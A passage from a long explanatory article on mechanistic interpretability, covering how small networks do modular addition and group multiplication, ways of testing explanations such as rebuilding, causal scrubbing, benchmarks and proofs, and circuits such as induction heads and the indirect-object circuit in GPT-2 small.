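and the same holds with sines in place of cos wa, cos wb and the last cosine. The midpoint is therefore at half the angle of the sum, or directly opposite. For 3 and 5 modulo 7 it is at 205.7°, and doubling this gives 411.4°, which is the angle of 1 again. The pair 0 and 1 has the same sum, and its midpoint is at 25.7°, on the other side of the centre. Doubling that angle gives 51.4° as well. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the possible answers divide the disc into slices. Zhong and colleagues named this method the pizza, and called the method of Nanda and colleagues the clock.

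The pizza has a weakness. If two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the slices meet. The logit is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)),

and the first factor shrinks towards zero for such pairs. A network reduced to one circle got only 32.8% of all pairs right. Using several frequencies helps, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another.

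The extra factor can be used to tell the methods apart. The logit of the right answer depends on the difference between *a* and *b* in a pizza network, but shouldn't in a clock network. Zhong and colleagues measured the share of the logit's variation that remains among pairs with the same difference. This share was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the ordinary one. They also varied how much attention could depend on the input. As the allowed dependence increased, the method that networks learned changed fairly sharply from the pizza to the clock. For wider networks, this change required more dependence.

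Many of the networks fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy passed a strict test for circular embeddings, and for networks with two to four layers the figure was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. Zhong and colleagues left these for later work. Some may have narrowly failed the test, but most of the networks that solved this very simple task in their experiments have not been fully explained.

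### How an MLP can double an angle

The pizza method needs something that doubles the midpoint's angle. Zhong and colleagues ran the MLP on every possible input and showed that it doubles the angle, but their test didn't explain how. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found an explanation in the weights. The neurons together estimate the area under a curve.

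Suppose the midpoint is at angle θ, and ignore its distance from the centre. Each neuron has its own phase φ, an angle that its input weights determine, and its activation is ReLU(cos(θ + φ)). Its output weight for the answer *c* is cos(wc + 2φ), so the phase on the output side is twice the phase on the input side. With very many neurons, whose phases cover the whole circle evenly, the sum over neurons approaches an integral:

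∫ ReLU(cos(θ + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(2θ − wc).

Since 2θ is the angle of a + b, the right-hand side is two-thirds of the clock's score. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the estimate of the area. If θ and *c* are both 0, the exact area is 0.667. Eight evenly spaced neurons give an estimate of 0.785, and sixteen give 0.693. The main network that Yip and colleagues studied has 512 neurons shared among four frequencies, and its sums were within 3% to 5% of the exact integrals.

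In that network, the output phases are almost exactly double the input phases. Yip and colleagues trained 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151, every neuron that wasn't mostly constant had the same main frequency on its input and output sides. In 78 of those 100, the output phases were close to double the input phases at all frequencies. The explanation therefore fits many of these networks well, but not all. Yip and colleagues also used it to prove, from the weights alone, limits on the MLP's error.

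They also explained why the clock formula fits the network's logits better than the pizza formula does, explaining 98% of the variance against 86%. This was puzzling because the network has fixed attention and so can't multiply the way the clock does. Most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency, and this second signal raises the right answer's logit when the two numbers are nearly opposite, which is where the pizza is weak. Zhong and colleagues had noticed the extra circles but thought they mattered little for the network's answers.

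A good fit to the logits is therefore poor evidence about the method. Nanda and colleagues' clock formula explained 95% of the variance in their network's logits, but it can fit a pizza network's logits equally well. Their analysis of the attention heads is better evidence that the network multiplies. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) generated logits from each formula and found that either formula explained 81% of the variance in the other's logits. To identify the method in its own networks, the paper tested whether adding the pizza formula improved the fit, which it hardly did, and repeated Zhong and colleagues' test of the difference between *a* and *b*.

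*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also found the trigonometric products in a very different network, an image generator that receives pictures of two numbers and must produce a picture of their sum. Its attention layer contained the separate sines and cosines for each number, and its MLP contained the products of these.

### Writing down the weights that training finds

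*Grokking modular arithmetic* (Andrey Gromov, 2023) came closest to turning this kind of understanding into a design. It gave a formula for every weight in a network that does modular addition and compared these weights with trained ones.

The architecture is simpler than a transformer. For addition modulo *p*, it has 2p inputs, one for each possible value of each number, followed by one hidden layer and *p* outputs. The neurons have no biases, and each hidden neuron squares its total instead of applying ReLU. With a modulus of 97, each hidden neuron has 291 weights. A neuron with frequency *k* gets two random phases, φ₁ and φ₂, and these weights:

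- from the first number *n*: cos(2πkn/p + φ₁)
- from the second number *m*: cos(2πkm/p + φ₂)
- to the answer *q*: cos(2πkq/p + φ₁ + φ₂)

The squaring supplies the multiplication. If A and B are the two angles on the input side, then (cos A + cos B)² contains 2·cos A·cos B, which equals cos(A + B) + cos(A − B). Multiplying cos(A + B) by the output weight gives

½ · cos(2πk(n + m − q)/p)

plus another wave. The phases have dropped out of this term, so it is the same for every neuron with that frequency and adds up across neurons. The squaring also creates several unwanted waves, but they still contain random phases, so they mostly cancel when there are many neurons. The written network is therefore approximate, and becomes more accurate as it gets wider.

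Gromov trained the same architecture with plain gradient descent and with AdamW, a common variant that includes weight decay. Both produced weights close to waves. The formula requires φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ to be 0, where φ₃ is the phase on the output side. In the trained networks this quantity clustered strongly around 0, more tightly with AdamW.

The trained weights have the same form as the ones Gromov designed, but their individual values differ. Trained neurons contain some noise in addition to their main wave, even at the end of training. Their phases also aren't random. Training adjusts them so that the unwanted waves cancel better, and the trained networks reach perfect accuracy with fewer hidden neurons than the designed ones.

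Yip and colleagues object that waves in the weights aren't enough to show that trained networks use Gromov's algorithm. The measured phases partly answer this objection, since the algorithm depends on them, but ablations like those of Nanda and colleagues would be a stronger test. A theorem by Morwani and colleagues, as restated in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), also supports the idea that trained networks use the algorithm. It applies to two-layer networks with at least 4(p − 1) squaring neurons. If such a network has the largest possible margin, which is the gap between the right answer's score and the highest score of any wrong answer, its weights must be waves that satisfy Gromov's condition on the phases. It must also use every frequency, unlike the transformer that used five. The theorem doesn't prove that training always reaches the largest margin.

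The same design works for some other tasks. To compute n² + m² modulo *p*, Gromov replaced *n* and *m* in the input weights with their squares, and the network was 100% accurate. For (n + m)², the written network got only about half the answers right, because most squares have two square roots and the formula can use only one. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) gives written weights for adding more than two numbers. A network trained to add four numbers modulo 11 had "qualitatively similar weights", though it had 5,000 hidden neurons.

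Gromov knew of a 2022 blog post in which Nanda and Tom Lieberum had described the transformer's method, so reverse-engineering may have helped Gromov design the network. But neither the formula nor training works for every task that is simple to define. For n³ + nm² + m, Gromov found no formula, and trained networks got at most 1% of new cases right.

### A dispute about permutations

Modular addition is one example of combining two operations from a group, which is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as rotations of a shape or ways of reordering a list. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) asked whether networks trained to combine operations from other groups use a generalised form of the angle method. Their main example was the 120 ways of reordering five items, where the result depends on which reordering comes first.

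Their explanation uses representations, which assign a matrix ρ(a) to each operation *a* so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined operation. They proposed that the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each answer *c* by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where *c⁻¹* is the operation that undoes *c*. If *c* is right, the product is the matrix for doing nothing, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2·cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock is a special case.

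One simple choice for reorderings is a 5 × 5 matrix whose 1s mark where each item goes. The trace counts the items that stay in place. The right answer scores 5, and any other scores at most 3, because no reordering moves just one item. Removing a constant part from these matrices leaves the standard representation. Chughtai and colleagues found this representation in the trained network, together with one that records only whether a reordering takes an odd or even number of swaps. The scores from these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and using those scores alone lowered the loss by 70%.

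Dashiell Stander and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the same kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023). They argued that it sorts operations into cosets rather than multiplying matrices. A coset here is a set such as "all reorderings that move item 5 to position 2". Cosets are enough to find the answer. If *b* moves an item to position 4 and *a* moves whatever is in position 4 to position 2, then doing *b* and then *a* moves the item to position 2. Tracking this for all five items gives the whole reordering.

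The accounts are hard to separate because they overlap mathematically. Each entry of the 5 × 5 matrix is 1 for the reorderings in one coset and 0 for the rest. So if a network used these cosets, we would also expect to find the standard representation in its embedding and a good fit to its logits. The disagreement is about what the hidden neurons do between the embedding and the output.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, proposed an explanation that draws on both. Their "ρ-set circuit" uses a set of vectors, and multiplying them by any matrix of a representation only reorders the set. When the operations are reorderings of a list, the set can contain one vector per item. The vectors belong to the representation, and the operations that turn one particular vector into another form a coset. Wu and colleagues describe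 their work as a step towards unifying the earlier explanations, and they tested their own with proofs about the accuracy of trained networks.

So two teams had published detailed explanations of very similar networks, with ablations, and still disagreed about the algorithm. Chughtai and colleagues also found that networks trained from different random starts used different representations and learned them in different orders. They concluded that training produces circuits from one family, but that studying one network doesn't reveal which of those circuits another network has.

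### Ordinary addition, and programs from recurrent networks

Ordinary addition involves carrying, so a network can't just treat every number as a point on one circle. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) took apart a one-layer transformer that adds whole numbers of a fixed length. The network splits the work into parallel streams, one for each digit of the answer, and uses different methods for different digit positions. Quirke and Barez also identified a rare kind of sum on which the network's loss was high and explained why. The network's method looks more like a collection of special-purpose parts than the single formula for modular addition.

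All of these analyses took a lot of manual work. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the process for small recurrent networks with MIPS, a system that converts a trained network into Python code. MIPS first tries to describe the network's internal state with whole numbers. It then treats the network as a machine that moves between a limited number of states, and searches for a short formula that gives each new state.

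Parity is a simple example, because the network only has to track whether it has read an odd or even number of 1s. Its activations might form two clusters, which the system could label 0 and 1. It could then list the new label for each pair of old label and next bit. The four results match exclusive-or (XOR), so the program is a loop with a single line: new state = old state XOR bit.

MIPS produced a working program for 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. GPT-4 solved 30 by writing code directly, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 didn't. GPT-4 is now an old model, so we can't infer much about current models from this comparison. The more lasting result is that MIPS used no human-written code as training data, so each program had to come from the network. MIPS failed on almost half of the tasks, even though a small recurrent network can learn all of them.

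### Knowing what to look for

These networks are tiny, and their tasks have exact answers. For modular addition, researchers could check an explanation against every possible input. They could also use established mathematics, including waves on a circle, representations and cosets. Their main achievement was to recognise these structures in the weights.

Researchers didn't at first recognise the mathematics behind how trained networks do modular multiplication. Gromov's networks learned the task, but Gromov couldn't find a formula for their weights. Furuta and colleagues (2024) later trained transformers on it and reported that the transformers used all frequencies, with no simple pattern like the one for addition. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) found such a pattern, which appears only when the numbers are put in a different order.

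The right order comes from discrete logarithms. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, and the exponent is the number's discrete logarithm. Since 3 is 3¹ and 5 is 3⁵, we can multiply them by adding the exponents, which gives 3⁶ = 1. This is correct because 15 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. Multiplying numbers is therefore the same as adding their exponents modulo 6. If we list the numbers by exponent, as 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, weights that looked irregular become a few simple waves. Nguyen notes that Doshi and colleagues (2024) had already written weights for multiplication, using squaring neurons, and that these weights contain the discrete logarithm.

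The weights had a simple structure, but the earlier analysis missed it because it used the usual order of the numbers. Number theory textbooks cover discrete logarithms, so researchers had a good chance of finding the right order eventually. For a task such as recognising cats, nobody has a list of candidate structures to try.

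## Testing an explanation by rebuilding, proof and known answers

Ablations and a good fit to the network's outputs weren't enough to settle the dispute about permutations. Researchers have developed stricter tests, which can show that an explanation is wrong or incomplete.

### Curve detectors written by hand

One such test is to write new weights from the explanation. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tried this with the curve detectors in InceptionV1, ten neurons that each respond to curves at a different angle.

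In the trained network, early layers detect edges, later layers combine the edges into lines and slight curves, and curve detectors combine those lines and slight curves. A curve detector has positive weights from detectors for lines that run along the curve. Suppose a simplified arch detector looks at three places. It gives a weight of +1 to a rising line on the left, a flat line in the middle and a falling line on the right. It gives −1 to a falling line on the left or a rising line on the right. An arch scores 3, a straight flat line scores 1 and a cup scores −1, so a threshold of 2 picks out the arch.

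Rotating this pattern gives the detectors for other angles. Many of the neurons in earlier layers also come in rotated families, so one rule covers many weights. The circuit has around 50,000 weights, but a short program can generate them. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a 2020 conference talk, Olah describes one in Python that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, and calls the result a "clean room reimplementation", meaning that it didn't copy the original weights.

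Cammarata and colleagues tested both sets of detectors on artificial curves of many sizes and angles, and the written detectors responded much as the trained ones did. The written detectors were less robust to colours and textures, so the explanation left out whatever makes the trained ones robust to these. The test on artificial curves also didn't measure how well InceptionV1 would classify photographs with the written detectors in place of its own.

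The explanation had another gap, which the rebuilding didn't reveal. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders, which find directions in a layer's activations that are active only occasionally. Some of these directions were curve detectors for angles that no single neuron covered. The earlier work missed them because it looked at individual neurons. Rebuilding tests only the parts included in the copy, so a working copy doesn't show that the explanation is complete.

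A copy can also give the same answers as the original by a different method. For example, a copy written to use the Clock algorithm for modular addition would match a trained network that uses the Pizza algorithm. A knowledgeable builder may also fill gaps in an explanation without noticing, as with Mehta and colleagues' 200-word descriptions.

### Swapping activations

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests an explanation on the trained network itself. An explanation implies that some differences between inputs don't matter to a given part of the network. The tester replaces that part's activation with its activation on another input that differs only in those ways. If the explanation is right, the network should perform as well as before.

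The compiled network that reports what fraction of the tokens so far are "x" gives a final answer of 1/2 on the input "x a c x". Its MLP records only whether a token is an x, so replacing the MLP's activation for "a" with its activation for "c" leaves the answer at 1/2. If the MLP instead recorded whether a token is a consonant, x and c would be interchangeable, and replacing the activation for the last x with the one for c would also leave the answer unchanged. The answer actually drops to 1/4, so that explanation is wrong. If a part is irrelevant according to the explanation, the tester can replace its activation with one from any input.

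Swapped activations have an advantage over zeros because the network really produces them. But the results still depend on testers' choices. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that researchers use several competing definitions of a successful test and many kinds of ablation, which give different results. A network's average performance can also hide errors that cancel out.

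Many studies of circuits use a weaker test, which removes everything outside the proposed circuit and checks whether the network can still do the task. A circuit might pass because it can do the task alone, even if the whole network does it differently. In 2025, Gao and colleagues trained transformers whose weights were mostly zero, then pruned them to get small, readable circuits for narrow tasks. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* reports a replication of their main results and evidence that the circuits don't reflect the model's "true computations".

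### Networks with a known mechanism

To test a method for discovering circuits, researchers need networks whose circuits they already know. Tracr can compile such networks, but Gupta and colleagues note that they differ a lot from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they have no superposition. A method could therefore do well on compiled networks and still fail on trained ones.

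*InterpBench* is a collection of 86 transformers trained by gradient descent to follow a given design. The training method assigns each part of the design to a particular attention head or MLP. It then runs the design on one input, but replaces one variable's value with its value from a second input. It makes the same swap in the activations of the assigned head or MLP, and adjusts the weights until the network's output matches the design's.

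This doesn't quite guarantee that the network follows the design. Suppose the design calculates 3x + 2 in part A, and the network adds up the outputs of A and two other parts, B and C. If A gives 3x + 2, B gives x and C gives −x, then every answer is right, and swapping A's activation has exactly the effect that the design predicts. But B and C can still affect the output. When x is 1, the network gives 5, but if we then give B its activation for x = 4, the network gives 8. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a penalty for any change in the output when they swap the activations of parts outside the design.

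Of the 86 designs, 85 are programs compiled with Tracr. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs, and the other 59 come from a similar collection called TracrBench. The last is a simplified version of a circuit that researchers found in GPT-2. That circuit identifies which of two people a sentence should name next.

In these networks, a person chooses the method and where each step happens, and gradient descent sets the weights. The weights look much more like those of ordinary trained networks than Tracr's do. When Gupta and colleagues removed parts of the networks, the effects on accuracy were also closer to those in ordinary networks.

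They used 16 of the networks to compare five methods for discovering circuits:

- ACDC tests connections one at a time and discards those that hardly affect the output.
- Subnetwork probing learns which parts it can switch off. They tested a version for whole parts and another for connections.
- Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of each connection, which is faster than testing each one.
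- A variant of edge attribution patching averages the gradients over several intermediate activations.

ACDC clearly beat the version of subnetwork probing for whole parts, with a p-value of about 0.0004. An earlier comparison, which used circuits people had worked out by hand, was much less clear. The averaged variant of edge attribution patching was highly competitive with ACDC, but the plain version did poorly. This is useful evidence about which methods to prefer, but each network performs only one task and so has too few features to show superposition. We can't tell from good results here whether a method would work on a language model.

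### A puzzle with every weight in view

The trading firm Jane Street gave people a similar test, described in its *Can you reverse engineer our neural network*. The firm published all the weights of a network that output 0 for almost every text, and asked people to work out what the network did. The network had about 2,500 layers, and a designer had written its weights, which were all whole numbers.

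A student named Alex started from the output. The last two layers compare 16 numbers with 16 fixed targets. For a number *v* and a target *t*, the network calculates

ReLU(v − t − 1) − 2·ReLU(v − t) + ReLU(v − t + 1),

which is 1 if *v* equals *t* and 0 for any other whole number. The output neuron adds up the 16 results and has a bias of −15, so it gives 1 only if all of them match.

Alex couldn't trace the rest by hand. Merging neurons that only passed values along reduced the problem from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but general-purpose solvers still couldn't find an input that gave 1. Alex then considered what a puzzle designer would choose, and guessed a function that is hard to run backwards. The layer widths repeated in 32 identical blocks, which suggested a hash function, a procedure that scrambles a text into a fixed-length code. Alex compared the network's activations with several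 common hashes of a test input and found that MD5 matched.

Alex then matched the neurons to the variables in MD5 and found a mistake that Jane Street hadn't known about. For texts longer than 32 characters, the network stores the length incorrectly. A length of 384 bits should become the two bytes 128 and 1, since 128 + 256 = 384, but the network puts 384 in the first byte. Finding this mistake is strong evidence that Alex understood the network. Even knowing the whole algorithm, Alex couldn't work out which text would give 1, because MD5 is designed to be hard to reverse. Alex found the answer, a pair of English words, by trying combinations from a large word list.

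The weights had no noise or superposition, and each one had a purpose. But Alex still needed an idea from outside the network, just as Nguyen needed discrete logarithms to explain modular multiplication.

### Proving that a network is accurate

The tests so far usually cover a sample of inputs, but a proof can cover all of them. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations of small transformers to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. Each transformer has one attention head and no MLP, and is trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The 151 trained transformers had an average accuracy of 99.92%.

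The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies a number's attention by about 3.44. The hardest case for this method is a sequence like 61, 61, 61, 62, where 62 gets 3.44/6.44 of the attention, or 53%, and the three 61s together get 47%. If the copying were exact, the output would still be 62. In the trained networks, copying is less reliable for numbers below about 7, but the largest of four random numbers is that small in only about one sequence in 8,000.

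The simplest proof is to run the network on all 64⁴ sequences, almost 17 million. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the network works. But there would be about 10¹⁸ sequences of ten numbers.

Knowing the network's structure shortens the proof. The head outputs a weighted average of what it copies, so if the network is right on (10, 10, 50, 30), (20, 20, 50, 30) and a few similar sequences, it must also be right on (10, 20, 50, 30). The proof therefore only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers. Even shorter proofs avoid checking every combination of three by treating parts of the network separately.

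| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Avoid checking every combination of three numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without using the fact that some quantities hardly vary | 2 million | 34.9% |

The guarantee falls because a proof has to cover the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. Causal scrubbing replaces an unexplained activation with a typical value, but a proof must allow for the most harmful one. A better explanation therefore allows a shorter proof, because cases that work alike need only one check, and a tighter bound, because less is left to worst-case assumptions. The last two rows of the table show the bound tightening, since one extra fact about the network doubles the guarantee with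 about the same amount of computation.

Gross and colleagues also found that the guarantee depends on how accurate the explanation is. Some of their proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to, and these proofs gave better guarantees for networks in which that assumption was closer to true. The trend was clearest for one type of proof, where it accounted for 41% of the variation between networks.

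The unexplained remainder was small, but it weakened the proof a great deal. In the weights that determine attention, the main pattern is about 620 times stronger than the next one. These weights are a product of several matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

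If 100 parts each add an error of up to 0.01, the worst possible total is 1, but errors with random signs typically add up to about 0.1. A proof can use the smaller figure only if it can show that the errors largely cancel out. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they do. This matters more for deep networks, where errors can build up over many layers. The researchers suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

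### AlgZoo and the meaning of full understanding

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, works on estimates of this kind. In January 2026 it released *AlgZoo*, a set of test cases consisting of recurrent networks and transformers that learned simple algorithmic tasks. These networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and the largest one that ARC more or less fully understands has 32.

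For ARC, explaining a network means producing a mechanistic estimate of its loss, or of a related measure such as accuracy. The estimate must be deduced from the weights. The usual method is instead to run the network on random inputs and count the mistakes. Saying that a network with ten possible answers will be right 10% of the time is a very crude mechanistic estimate. A good one should be at least as accurate as random sampling that uses the same amount of computation.

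ARC has a stricter standard for full understanding, which it calls surprise accounting. Each yes-or-no fact about the weights that an explanation depends on, and that could have been otherwise, counts as one bit of surprise. Any surprise left in the network's accuracy after the explanation is added to the total. The total should be no larger than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights. A list of thousands of separate checks would fail, even if it predicted the accuracy perfectly.

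ARC has worked longest on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For 0.3, 1.2, −0.5, the answer is the first position. The network reads one number *x* at a time and updates its hidden neurons *h*:

h ← ReLU(W₁h + W₂x)

After the last number, a third set of weights turns *h* into a score for each position.

The smallest of the three networks ARC describes takes two numbers as input, so it only has to find the smaller one. It has two hidden neurons and 10 parameters, and makes about one mistake in 13,000. Its output follows a different linear formula in each of six regions of possible inputs. ARC checked these regions one by one and estimated the error rate almost exactly. The explanation used 14 bits for the signs and sizes of weights, 4 for comparisons between coefficients, and about 22 for two near-equalities. The total of about 40 bits is plausibly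 what training had to select for, so ARC counts this network as fully understood.

The analysis also led to a written network that is always right. Its two hidden neurons end with the values ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁), where x₀ is the first number and x₁ the second. The first position's score is the first neuron's value minus the second's, and the second position's score is the reverse. For the numbers 3 and 5, the neurons' values are 2 and 0, so the scores are 2 and −2, and the network correctly chooses the first position.

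| Numbers in the sequence | Parameters in the trained network | Accuracy of the trained network | Accuracy of ARC's written network | ARC's assessment of its understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | Over 99.99% | 100% | Full |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less full |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% | Incomplete |

The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden neurons, and ARC worked out roughly what five of them do. Two of the five keep track of the largest number so far. Let *p* and *q* be their activations. At each step, the new *p* is ReLU(p + q), and the new *q* is ReLU(x − p − q), using the old values on the right-hand side. For the sequence 2, 5, 3, this gives:

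| Number read | p | q | p + q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The sum is the largest number so far, as long as that number is positive. The other three neurons use these two to find the largest number when one recent number is left out. This is useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number.

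ARC extended this idea to write a network that leaves out each of the ten numbers in turn. It has 22 hidden neurons (726 parameters) and is more accurate than the trained network ARC had set out to explain. But most of its neurons don't correspond to any in the trained network, so ARC could write it without understanding the trained one.

The trained network was hard to explain for several reasons. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, so it is hard to study a few of them separately. The descriptions of the first five are approximate, and the errors grow as later neurons build on earlier ones. Checking every linear region is no longer practical, because their number grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as random sampling does.

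The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. The curve circuit has about a hundred times as many weights as the 432-parameter network, and Astra's Breakout network has nearly fifty times as many, yet both were easier to explain. The curve detectors repeat one pattern at many angles, and the Breakout network was built to a plan, while the 432-parameter network has much less of this regularity. The explanations were also held to different standards, since neither the curve detectors nor the Breakout network had to pass ARC's test.

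ARC's standard requires a good estimate of a network's average performance, which a computer program could produce without anybody being able to follow how the program reached it. People might object to this, but ARC accepts it and says that its approach may not count as "interpretability". Meeting the standard might therefore not help a designer write weights. But the standard does expose gaps that are easy to miss in a plausible description, as with ARC's own account of the five neurons.

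Readers of the post have since explained more of the 432-parameter network. One reader closely matched the activations of four neurons with a formula based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. Another set every input except the two largest to zero and found that accuracy rose to 100%, so the mistakes come from the other eight numbers. This reader also noticed that after a large number arrives, the same neurons tend to switch on and off in the same order. Once that order is known, the network's remaining steps combine into a single linear formula, which standard mathematics can analyse. But both readers found these patterns partly by running the network, and neither reported an accuracy estimate deduced from the weights.

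## What has been recovered from language models

Nobody has explained a whole language model. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has about 124 million weights, and ARC has not fully explained a network with 432. Researchers instead choose one behaviour, such as continuing a repeated phrase, and look for the parts of the model that produce it. They have explained several behaviours this way, some in great detail, but each account leaves gaps.

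### Induction heads

Language models are good at continuing text that repeats itself. If a story gives a character's full name once, the model can predict the surname the next time the first name appears. Much of this ability comes from induction heads, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2021. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, an induction head predicts B when A appears again. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) points out that this can work even on text unlike the training data, because the head relies on the current text rather than on remembered word pairs.

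The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, describe how they work together. Take the sequence "blue fox ran blue". A previous-token head in an early layer adds a record of the preceding token at each position:

| Position | Token | Record of the preceding token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | blue | none |
| 2 | fox | blue |
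| 3 | ran | fox |
| 4 | blue | ran |

The induction head, in a later layer, then works at position 4. Its query is the current token, "blue", and its keys are the records in the last column. The query matches the key at position 2, where the token is "fox". The head copies "fox" and raises that token's logit, so the model predicts "fox" next.

A person could write these weights by hand. Suppose that, as in Tracr, each token has its own coordinate, and a second set of coordinates holds the preceding token. The previous-token head attends one position back and copies the first set there into the second set at the current position. The induction head's W_QK matrix needs one large number per token, linking its coordinates in the two sets. Its W_OV matrix copies the attended token to the output.

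Trained induction heads can be almost as simple. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found a readable structure in the heads' weight matrices. They proved that, for a modified transformer and a minimal task, training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights. In experiments, only three of those dimensions accounted for the emergence of the head.

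Larger models also depend on induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes setting the output of every induction head to zero while models predicted artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights then did no better than chance. A model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance, so it must have had some other way of doing part of the task. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

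These results show what induction heads are needed for, but not everything they do. Wang and colleagues found induction heads in GPT-2 small whose output mainly gives later heads the position where a name appeared earlier. The standard mechanism alone would not have been enough to predict this use.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences that name two people and then name one of them again as the giver of something. For example, "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave a drink to" should be followed by "Mary". The model gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. To find out how, the researchers worked backwards from the output, replacing the signal from one head to another with the signal from a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, and measuring how much the prediction changed.

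They found a circuit of 26 attention heads, out of 144 in the model. Three groups do most of the work:

- Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and record its position.
- S-inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it reduces attention to "John". The S stands for "subject".
- Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

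The induction heads also help locate the first "John", using information from previous-token heads. Unlike the ordinary name movers, two negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues suggest that this might keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

The researchers did not expect the last group, which they called backup name movers. When they removed all the name movers, these heads took over, so the logit difference between the two names fell by only 5%. Removing a part to learn what it does can therefore be misleading, since the rest of the network may behave differently without it.

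The full model's average logit difference is 3.56. When Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations, the difference fell to about 3.10, or 87% of the original. They then tested the circuit's completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model. If the circuit included everything relevant, both should get worse by the same amount. This held for random selections of heads and for whole groups. But a search for the worst selection found a gap of 3.09 between the circuit and the model, almost as large as the full model's logit difference. GPT-2 must therefore have ways of choosing the name that the circuit leaves out.

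The circuit also includes no MLPs. GPT-2 could still do the task with any one MLP after the first removed, but not with all of them removed. Wang and colleagues did not explain the MLPs' role, and they could not explain what makes the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

The explanation predicted that a sentence repeating both names would cause errors, because the model detects the duplicated name. When the researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time. When the added sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

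The 87% figure now looks less reliable. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that such scores changed a great deal when the method of testing varied. A researcher can remove whole heads or single connections, replace activations with zeros, averages or values from another sentence, and do this at every token or only at some. Seven earlier studies had used seven different combinations. Wang and colleagues had defined their circuit by its connections but tested it by removing whole heads.

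Such scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports scores from 0.07 to 3.48 for circuits that process ambiguous sentences, where 1 matches the full model. A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out parts that work against the right answer, as the negative name movers do. The 87% is therefore an average for one kind of sentence under one test, not the share of the mechanism that has been explained.

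### Replacement models and their error terms

Accounts based on attention heads leave out the MLPs, whose neurons often respond to several unrelated things. In 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that includes them. They train a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. It has far more features than the MLPs have neurons, but only a few are active at a time. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They call the original model with this substitute in place of its MLPs the replacement model.

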